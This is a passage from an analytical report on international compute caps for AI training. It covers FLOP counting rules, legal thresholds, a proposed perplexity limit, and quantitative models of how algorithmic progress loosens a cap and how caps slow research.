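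The proposals differ on whether an 8-bit operation counts as a whole FLOP. Scher and colleagues count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so 8-bit operations count in full and nobody can gain by switching format. Erben and colleagues would count every operation equally, arguing that precision makes only a marginal difference to the capability of models trained with the same number of operations. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, although developers now do most of their training at 16 or 8 bits. If an authority converted in proportion to the number of bits, Miotti's limit of 10^24 would permit 4 × 10^24 operations at 8 bits, more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

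The site limit avoids this problem. Scher and colleagues measure a chip by its speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so an H100 gets the same score at 8 bits as at 16.

In the running example, the largest run grows fourfold a year, so a difference in counting rules that changes the compute count by a factor of two is equivalent to six months of growth, which is as long as some proposed pauses.

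### What counts toward the total

A rule must also specify which computation counts toward a model's total. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^26 for post-training, after spending 5 × 10^26 on having older models write synthetic training data. The total is 0.8 × 10^27 FLOP if only pretraining counts, 1.1 × 10^27 if post-training is included, and 1.6 × 10^27 if synthetic data generation is included as well. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the model is legal only if the rule counts pretraining alone.

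According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the European Union's AI Act counts the compute used in all activities meant to make a model more capable before release, and names pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Erben and colleagues recommend a narrower count. They would include a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's state at that moment. This would exclude failed runs and most synthetic data generation. One of their reasons is fairness, since a company that makes its own data would otherwise have a higher compute count than one that buys the same data.

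Leaving data generation out of the compute count seems reasonable for a reporting threshold, which only has to identify the largest models. It is riskier for a cap, because a developer that has reached its training limit has a strong reason to use spare compute to produce better data, and the cap would not limit how much it used.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a score, makes the boundary harder to draw because a second model often does the scoring. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, follows the EU formula and counts the scoring chips, 32 Nvidia B200s, for the whole of each reinforcement-learning stage. At the report's rate of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilization of 40%, those chips alone would perform 10^22 FLOP in four days. A developer subject to the MIRI draft would need to know whether that computation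 counts.

A compute cap also needs a rule for training that builds on an earlier model. If only new computing counts, a developer can take a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, add another 9 × 10^26, and reach almost twice the cap without either run exceeding it. A rule can prevent this by counting all the compute used to train the model, or by setting a separate limit on additions, as the MIRI draft does. Lawmakers have treated modified models differently. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a model as new if its fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

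Even with all of this settled, the count is an estimate. Erben and colleagues describe two methods, one based on the hardware used and the other on the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. Across 23 models with both estimates, the two differed by a factor of about 1.4. They want developers to report both, because a large gap could be a sign of a false declaration. A cap also needs to state which estimate applies. If the cap were 10^27 FLOP, for example, a run could fall under it at 8 × 10^26 by one method and exceed it at 1.1 × 10^27 by the other.

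In the running example, the cap of 10^27 FLOP covers all pretraining and post-training that went into a model, including the training of any earlier model it builds on. Every operation counts once, whatever its number format. Experiments and the generation of synthetic data don't count.

### Why the thresholds in current law are not caps

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission considers whether it exceeds 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or images. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports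 that the duties for the largest general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, have a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. They require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

None of these thresholds makes a larger training run illegal. Grok 4's run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the European threshold and five times each of the two American ones. A company could repeat that run as long as it carried out the duties. These laws therefore leave the policy limit at infinity in the formula for available compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes such a threshold as a filter that regulators can use to identify models that deserve a closer look.

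The difference in purpose also affects how the numbers should change. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because it now covers too many models and regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. A threshold with that purpose has to rise as the most advanced models use more compute. Miotti expects to lower the cap over time, because better algorithms make a run of any given size more dangerous, so the cap has to fall to keep preventing the same level of capability.

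### Limiting a result instead of an input

Both Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft use compute as a stand-in for capability. Miotti's also bans human-level AI regardless of how much compute it took, and *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues for a ban defined by the kind of AI. The problem with such a ban is that someone has to decide when a model falls under it. Pachocki's proposal is an attempt to define that point with a number developers can measure during training.

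The number is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both mean better predictions. Log-perplexity is the prediction error used in scaling laws, so developers already track it and can often forecast it from smaller runs.

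OpenAI measures loss mainly on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models below 0.8 brought large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (geometric mean) of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which ones.

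Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until researchers reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea, but Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

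A perplexity limit is attractive because better algorithms don't loosen it. Perplexity falls whether a developer uses more compute, better data or better methods, so it roughly tracks effective compute in pretraining. In the running example, a cap of 10^27 FLOP on physical compute allows effective compute of 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP after a year. A perplexity limit set at the level of the first model would still allow only 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, which a developer could then reach with about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP of physical compute.

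Pachocki concedes four difficulties. Developers test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores aren't comparable. Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki thinks researchers could find a fair comparison if companies were more open. That may work for companies that want a fair comparison, but a company trying to evade a limit could leave most code out of its training data, score badly on a test made of code, and still have a strong model in other fields. An agreed test would need to cover many kinds of text, and companies would have to keep it out of their training data.

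A second difficulty is that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Pachocki answers that progress on it has brought new abilities anyway, but also says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A negotiator choosing between limits of 0.72 and 0.70 would therefore know little more about the danger than one choosing between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

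Log-perplexity also has a floor above zero, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low that floor is. Near the floor, a small improvement in the score would mean a larger gain in intelligence than the same improvement would higher up. Limits set at equal intervals would therefore be further apart in capability closer to the floor, and measurement error would matter more there.

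The most serious of the four is that perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have stopped the larger GPT-4.5 but would have allowed most of that progress. To work as a general limit on capability, it would need a second rule for post-training that counts compute or tests the finished model.

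## Working out when a cap binds and how better algorithms loosen it

A cap starts to bind on the day a developer would otherwise have exceeded it. If the largest run uses C₀ FLOP today and grows by a factor of h each year, it reaches a cap of C after:

years until the cap binds = ln(C ÷ C₀) ÷ ln(h)

In the running example the cap equals the largest run at date 0, so it binds immediately. A cap of 10^28 FLOP would bind after 1.7 years and one of 10^29 after 3.3 years. A cap above the physical ceiling of 2 × 10^29 would never bind. But the ceiling is uncertain by at least a factor of ten, so a cap of 5 × 10^29 could bind if chips and power were more plentiful than expected.

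Real starting points are less certain. If compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI reports, a projection from Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025) reaches 10^28 FLOP in spring 2027, while one from GPT-6 Astra (about 10^27 FLOP in September 2026) reaches it in early 2028. So even if the growth rate is right, the date when a cap of 10^28 FLOP would bind is uncertain by most of a year.

### How many developers would reach it

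Smaller developers reach a cap later. If every developer's largest run grows fourfold a year, a company whose largest run is a tenth the size of the leader's reaches the cap 1.7 years after the leader.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) helps to estimate how many companies that involves. It projects how many notable models (those that are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise important) will exceed each level of compute. Epoch AI extrapolated the compute of the largest training run at 4.6-fold growth a year and assumed that other models would be distributed below it roughly as they were from 2010 to 2024. The first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The median projection was about 10 models above that threshold by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 projection was 61 in the conservative scenario and 528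 in the aggressive one.

An analyst can adapt these counts to a cap of 10^27. If compute grows 4.6-fold a year, it rises tenfold in about 18 months, so the count of models above 10^27 should trail the count above 10^26 by about that long. The first model at 10^27 would have appeared around August 2026, close to when GPT-6 Astra appeared, and about 30 models would be above 10^27 by mid-2028.

These are counts of training runs, and one company may have done several. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run is more useful for assessing a new cap. Epoch AI found a historical median of three such models a year, and the trend leads to 11 in 2030. A cap at the level of the largest run would therefore hold back one developer on the first day and perhaps a handful within two years.

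### How a fixed cap loosens

Suppose a milestone needs R FLOP with date-0 algorithms, and algorithmic progress is a factor of g each year. Under a binding cap, physical compute stays at C, so effective compute after t years is C × g^t. The developer reaches the milestone when this equals R. Solving for t gives:

years to the milestone = ln(R ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

In the running example R is a thousand times C, so at g = 3.5 the milestone takes 5.5 years. Without the cap, physical compute also grows fourfold a year, so effective compute grows 14-fold a year and the milestone takes ln(1,000) ÷ ln(14) = 2.6 years. By then the largest run is about 3.8 × 10^28 FLOP, still below the physical ceiling.

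| Algorithmic progress a year (g) | Years without the cap | Years with the cap | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| 3.5 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

The same cap delays the milestone by three and a half years at one end of the table and by five months at the other. These figures hold g fixed, but a cap would probably lower it too, since Whitfill and colleagues treat algorithmic progress as partly a product of investment in compute.

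The cap matters less when g is high because compute then accounts for less of the progress. With a cap at the date-0 level, the milestone takes 1 + ln(h) ÷ ln(g) times as long as it would without one. The cap doubles the wait if compute and algorithms improve at the same rate, but lengthens it by only a third at g = 60.

A cap can also be far below the physical ceiling and still not delay a particular milestone. In the running example, where g = 3.5, an uncapped developer reaches the milestone with a run of 3.8 × 10^28 FLOP, so any cap above that leaves the date unchanged. At g = 60, the uncapped developer needs only 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP, because algorithms improve so quickly that the milestone arrives before anyone can build a much larger cluster. A cap of 10^28 FLOP would therefore delay the milestone by about a year at g = 3.5 but not at all at g = 60.

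Nobody knows R for any milestone that matters, but an error in R matters less than an error in g. If the milestone needed ten times as much compute, reaching it under the cap would take 7.4 years instead of 5.5, and the delay would grow from 2.9 years to 3.9.

### Why estimates of g run from 3 to 60

Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. Most of this spread seems to come from differences in what researchers measured.

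The low end comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two later figures: a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about threefold by Gundlach and colleagues, who used the falling prices of open models and removed the part of the decline due to cheaper hardware. The agreement is only limited reassurance, because prices mostly reflect the cost of running a model, while Ho and colleagues studied the compute needed to train one.

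The high end comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, in which Aaron Scher estimates 16- to 60-fold a year. He combined Epoch AI's figures for training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, a measure of capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each score, he took the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast that compute fell. He then averaged the rates across scores, using weights he chose by judgment. The result was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 58-fold.

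A comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that the result depends on a few models, mainly Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The commenter argues that these models' developers made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, which makes later models look like a huge improvement. The commenter expects Scher's method to give roughly the older estimates if those models are excluded.

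Scher's number is still useful, but the objection limits what it can be used for. He measured catching up, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody has reached it. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is attainable and can often train on the leader's outputs, advantages that the first developer to reach a milestone doesn't have. In the running example nobody has reached the milestone, so the time until someone does depends on progress at the frontier, where the lower estimates are probably more accurate. The higher estimates are more relevant to how soon a small developer, or someone with hidden chips, can match an existing model.

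Estimates of algorithmic progress also differ in whether they include post-training. Estimates based on text prediction leave it out, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Estimates based on benchmark scores include it, but those scores also rise when a model uses more inference compute on each question. A developer that lets a model reason for longer can reach the same score with a smaller training run, and this will appear in the estimate as better algorithms.

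Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* observes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months, around the time capabilities began improving faster. This makes it hard for researchers to separate their effects. An index built from the WeirdML V2 tests showed no acceleration. Those tests gave models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning may have done little to prepare models for those conditions.

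Better data also counts toward g. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* describes a small-scale study of open training recipes and public text collections released each year from 2019 to 2025, in which most of the gain in pretraining efficiency came from the text.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, avoids many of these problems by holding the task and hardware fixed. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, and the recorded improvements multiply to a 33-fold speedup. Over roughly two years, that is a five- to sevenfold speedup per year.

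But the contest measures time, while a cap on training compute limits operations. Code that keeps a chip busier saves time without reducing FLOP, so a cap would loosen more slowly than the contest suggests. The contest also uses a small model, which may bias the result the other way, by understating how much a cap would loosen for larger models. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach et al.) tested algorithms from 2012 to 2023 and reports larger efficiency gains at larger scales.

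A range of 3 to 10 seems reasonable for the time to a new milestone on this evidence, with 60 as a stress test. But most of the evidence predates 2026, and progress may have sped up since.

### What the 2026 acceleration says about algorithms

The most striking sign of a speed-up is the loss data that OpenAI published in November, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI capabilities. They fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity over time and found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

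The curve doesn't show that algorithmic progress became seven times faster, because it combines the effects of compute and algorithms on loss. The change is also too large to be a simple acceleration of the usual trend. Suppose that each doubling of effective compute lowers log-perplexity by the same amount. If OpenAI's effective compute in pretraining had been growing 14-fold a year before 2026, as in the running example, a fall 7.1 times as fast would require growth of 14^7.1, or more than a hundred million-fold a year. Under scaling laws, the required growth would be even larger, because each doubling helps less as loss falls. Either OpenAI's pretraining had been improving much more slowly than the industry trend, or something besides effective compute affected the scores.

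gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that pretraining had stalled. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale it up for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of research at once and then used compute that had built up in the meantime. If that is right, an average over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying rate than either of the two lines. Log-perplexity fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematical problems, about 0.06 a year over roughly four years. That is less than three times the slope before 2026.

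Measurement could also explain some of the contrast. Zvi Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some of the earlier progress. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

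OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. This attribution doesn't separate the contribution of research from that of compute, so the public evidence doesn't support assigning any particular share to algorithms. If OpenAI disclosed the training compute of all 13 models, analysts could compare models that used similar amounts, and the remaining differences in loss would mostly reflect algorithms and data.

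The split may not matter much for a cap at 10^27 FLOP, though. GPT-6 Astra's training run was about that size, so the cap might have allowed most of the fall in loss, whatever caused it.

Faster progress in loss also hasn't produced an equal jump in measured capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two capability indexes stayed on theirs. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

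There is stronger evidence of faster algorithmic progress at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). It ruled out more compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

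A doubling like this much more than doubles g. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, progress at twice the speed turns the running example's 14-fold yearly growth into 196-fold. Compute still grows fourfold, so the remaining factor of 49 has to come from better algorithms. At g = 49, the milestone takes 1.8 years under the cap, compared with 5.5 years at g = 3.5. Even the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, gives g = 7.7 and a wait of 3.4 years. The conversion is crude, but it suggests that an estimate of g from before 2026 could badly overstate how long a cap would last.

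### Whether a regulator can keep up

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that continued algorithmic progress would eventually make compute-based control infeasible. As training requires less compute, developers can train a dangerous model without exceeding the cap, so the regulator has to lower the cap. Later, such a model needs so little compute that people can train it on clusters too small to monitor or, in the extreme case, on a single consumer graphics card. Barnett classifies this kind of progress as almost impossible to reverse.

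The formula for the time to a milestone also shows when these later stages would arrive, if C is the most compute that an unmonitored site could use. The MIRI draft treaty would leave sixteen H100s unmonitored, and these can perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in nine months. They could reach the running example's milestone after 11.8 years at g = 3.5, 6.4 years at g = 10, and 3.6 years at g = 60. A single consumer card with a tenth of an H100's speed could reach it after 15.8, 8.6 and 4.8 years, respectively.

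Assuming one rate of progress throughout may make the danger look too distant, because progress could speed up once there is a model to copy. Suppose a developer working under the cap reaches the milestone after 5.5 years at g = 3.5, and the compute needed to match its model then falls 60-fold a year. The sixteen-chip site would catch up after 7.4 years in total instead of 11.8.

One reply to Barnett is that governments can keep lowering the cap. To hold effective compute at its date-0 level, they would have to divide the cap by g every year:

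cap after t years = C₀ ÷ g^t

At g = 3.5, the cap would have to fall 525-fold over five years, from 10^27 to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. At g = 10 it would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP, and at g = 60 to about 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about 20 minutes. Inspectors would lose the ability to enforce the cap long before it fell that low.

Regulators also wouldn't know g when setting the cap. Suppose they divided the cap by 3.5 each year when g was actually 10. Effective compute would still grow 2.9-fold a year, and a developer would reach the milestone after 6.6 years. That is earlier than the regulators intended, but a fixed cap would have lasted only three years. Lowering the cap can therefore be worthwhile even if the estimate of g is poor.

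Each reduction in the cap also affects more people. By Epoch AI's count, at least 324 models had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, three months after the first model passed 10^26. Violations also get harder to notice because they need fewer chips. A cap that at first constrains a few companies with enormous data centers could later constrain universities and small firms, many of which have hardware that inspectors would struggle to find.

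The other reply is to reduce g by restricting research. The time to a milestone is inversely proportional to ln(g), so moderate restrictions can have a large effect. Under the running example's cap, reducing g from 3.5 to 1.9 would double the wait to 11 years, as would cutting the cap a thousandfold at date 0.

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft includes a list of approved methods, so a developer that secretly found a better method could use it only on hidden chips or in runs too small to require monitoring.

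Enforcing restrictions on research would be harder than counting chips. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, which might be practical while few people can advance the frontier. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments could run secret programs. If AI systems learned to do the research, monitoring human researchers would accomplish much less. Improvements in data would also be hard to restrict, because people collect and filter text for many reasons unrelated to training frontier models.

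How well these replies work depends mostly on g. If g is 3.5-fold a year, governments could keep lowering the cap for almost five years before sites with fewer than 100 chips, which inspectors would struggle to find, could exceed it by running for nine months. If g is tenfold a year, 16 H100s could exceed the cap required by then in less than a month, so lowering the cap would work for that long only if governments also slowed algorithmic research.

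## Judging how far a cap slows research itself

The running example keeps algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year with or without the cap. That is probably wrong for some caps, because researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which take compute. A cap that limits experiments lowers g, so the milestone takes longer than 5.5 years to reach. How much longer depends on how much compute the experiments need and whether AI systems that do research can make up for the compute researchers lose.

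### A model in which experiments drive progress

Whitfill and colleagues built a model of this dependence from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, where C counts only training compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation, which is standard in the economics of ideas, gives the speed of algorithmic progress. Doubling experimental compute E multiplies that speed by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.

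Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. For this rate to stay constant, E^λ and A^β have to grow equally fast. That happens when:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

(Growth rates here are yearly changes in the natural logarithm, so fourfold growth in a year is a rate of 1.39.) If A grows faster than this, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the scale of experiments, and progress slows until the two grow at the same rate. While compute grows at its current rate, this adjustment has a half-life of months.

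Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + (λ ÷ β) × growth of E)

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's research compute, C and E grow at the same rate. The growth of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth of compute, so halving compute growth also halves the growth of the time horizon.

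This last step requires γ to be constant. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which fits a constant γ. So does the nearly straight line that Whitfill and colleagues found in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Its slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute lengthens the time horizon about 2.8-fold. But that comparison concerns only the first equation and offers no evidence that A grows because of experiments, and the conclusions about caps depend mostly on that claim.

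To estimate the effect of slower compute growth, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these projections, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the time needed to reach them comes after growth slows.

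The delays are even longer if returns to compute diminish, as the slight flattening in the Llama and Qwen data suggests they might. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

### Two caps that look alike

Those delays come from a shortage of money, but the same equations apply to delays caused by policy. The estimated slowdown is very different for a cap on training runs than for a cap on all research compute.

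Suppose a rule stops the growth of training runs but lets experiments keep growing. C then stops growing, while A keeps growing as before. Whitfill and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimate that λ/β is about 0.95 at OpenAI. At that value, the time horizon grows at 0.95 ÷ 1.95, or about 49%, of its old rate.

Adding human researchers lowers this figure. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace E with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is the number of researchers and α, about 0.67 at OpenAI, is the weight on their labor. If compute grows fourfold a year and staff 1.6-fold, A grows at:

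0.95 × (0.33 × 1.39 + 0.67 × 0.47) = 0.73

Before the cap, effective compute grew at 1.39 + 0.73 = 2.12. Under the cap it grows at 0.73, about a third as fast. The fraction is smaller because staff grow more slowly than compute, so algorithms contributed less of the progress before the cap.

Neither version is a reason to lower g. The training cap slows AI by stopping the growth of C. The running example already includes that effect, so the milestone still takes 5.5 years.

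If a rule freezes experimental compute as well, steady growth in A tends to zero in the version without labor. Progress doesn't stop, though. With E constant and r as the growth rate of A on the first day, the second equation has the solution:

A = (1 + β × r × t)^(1/β)

In the running example, r is ln 3.5, or 1.25. If β is 1, A grows linearly, reaching 2.25 after one year and 7.3 after five, when it is growing by only 17% a year. Uninterrupted growth would have taken A to 525 in those five years.

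| What happens to research inputs under the training cap | Growth of A | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute keeps growing fourfold a year | 3.5-fold a year | 5.5 |
| Experimental compute grows twofold a year | 1.9-fold a year | 11 |
| Experimental compute stays fixed and staff grow 1.6-fold a year | slows toward 1.35-fold a year | 18 |
| Experimental compute stays fixed and labor makes no difference | slows toward zero | 800 |

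In the second row, the logarithmic rate of progress halves, so the wait doubles. Counting the gradual slowdown, the wait would be nearer 10 years. The last two rows assume that β is 1. At β = 0.5, the 800 years become 49, and the ratio λ/β alone doesn't determine which figure is right. The last row shows how much depends on whether labor can replace compute, but it isn't a forecast.

Even the first row rests on an optimistic assumption about experiments. They would have to grow about 2,000-fold in 5.5 years, or fourfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. In the year to mid-2026 it grew more slowly, about 2.6-fold. A developer can outpace the stock for a while by taking a larger share of it. If its experiments grew only 3.3-fold a year from the start, g would be about 2.9 and the milestone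 would take 6.4 years. The physical ceiling causes that slowdown, so an analyst should also include it in the baseline without a cap and not count it as an effect of the policy.

### How much compute past discoveries took

A more direct way to judge how much compute research needs is to look up how much earlier discoveries used. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models when they came out. For each innovation, it uses the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

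These amounts of compute are small by current standards. The paper that introduced the transformer reported experiments totaling about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight H100s at 40% utilization could repeat in three and a half hours. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the transformer's main steps, took 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or a little over two days on the same chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they compute the same result more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model. But some of these nine need a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, for example, spreads a model's training across many chips, and its developers used hardware with a combined speed of 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or about fifty H100s.

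Barnett then asked what share of the listed innovations would have been possible under a cap. He considered limiting the total operations a researcher may use in some period, and limiting the hardware a researcher may own. An operations limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would a hardware limit of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

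This looks close to decisive for the running example's cap, since 10^27 FLOP is more than a million times the compute FlashAttention took. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's much stricter draft treaty would leave sites with sixteen H100s unmonitored, which is twice the hardware in Barnett's stricter case. The treaty's list of approved training methods would probably restrict research more than its limits on chips.

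The catalog could understate or overstate how much compute research needs. Papers describe the experiments that worked, so the figures leave out failed attempts and the later work of checking that a method still helps at a larger scale. The list also excludes post-training and closed labs' unpublished discoveries. These omissions make research appear to need less compute than it does. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for ideas that take little compute to test.

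Innovations have also been taking more compute. Among those that needed a significant amount, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. If this continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels could slow research. But a rule would have to limit a researcher's total compute to have this effect, because a project that uses 10^24 FLOP in total may consist of hundreds of runs, each well below a cap of 10^24.

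### Gains that grow with scale

Barnett weights every innovation equally, although a few have mattered far more than the rest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify those few in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers first altered one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same result. Most alterations less than doubled the compute needed. Together, the innovations they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7, so estimates that combine separate experiments can be far too high. Adding published figures for innovations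 they couldn't test brought the total to about 76, which left most of the factor of 22,000 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from a factor of 7.9 at an easy target to 29 at a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute developers used in 2017, the factor was about 77. At 2023 levels, it was about 350 even for an early version of the transformer. Chinchilla scaling added a factor of 3.7, also mainly at large scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the progress Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. They conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

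Ho and colleagues had concluded the opposite in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted statistical models to published results and found that changes in how performance scales with compute had contributed almost nothing to progress. Gundlach and colleagues' method suits this question better because they compared designs directly. In historical data, newer models are usually also larger, so a gain from scale is easily mistaken for a gain that came with time.

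However, the study extrapolates a long way, from around 10^16 FLOP to 10^22, and its largest transformers had 29 million parameters. It found little earlier work on how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers. It also covers innovations only up to 2023, which leaves out reasoning models.

Much of the transformer's benefit was available as soon as researchers had found it, so the 88% is not the share of progress that a cap prevents. If governments had frozen compute at its 2017 level and researchers had still made the same discoveries, a modern transformer would have been worth a factor of about 77 over an LSTM, compared with the full reconstructed gain of 3,360 at 2023 levels. On a logarithmic scale, 77 is a little over half of 3,360. By this rough measure, the freeze would have cut algorithmic progress by nearly half, which in the running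 example would move the milestone from 5.5 years to between 10 and 11.

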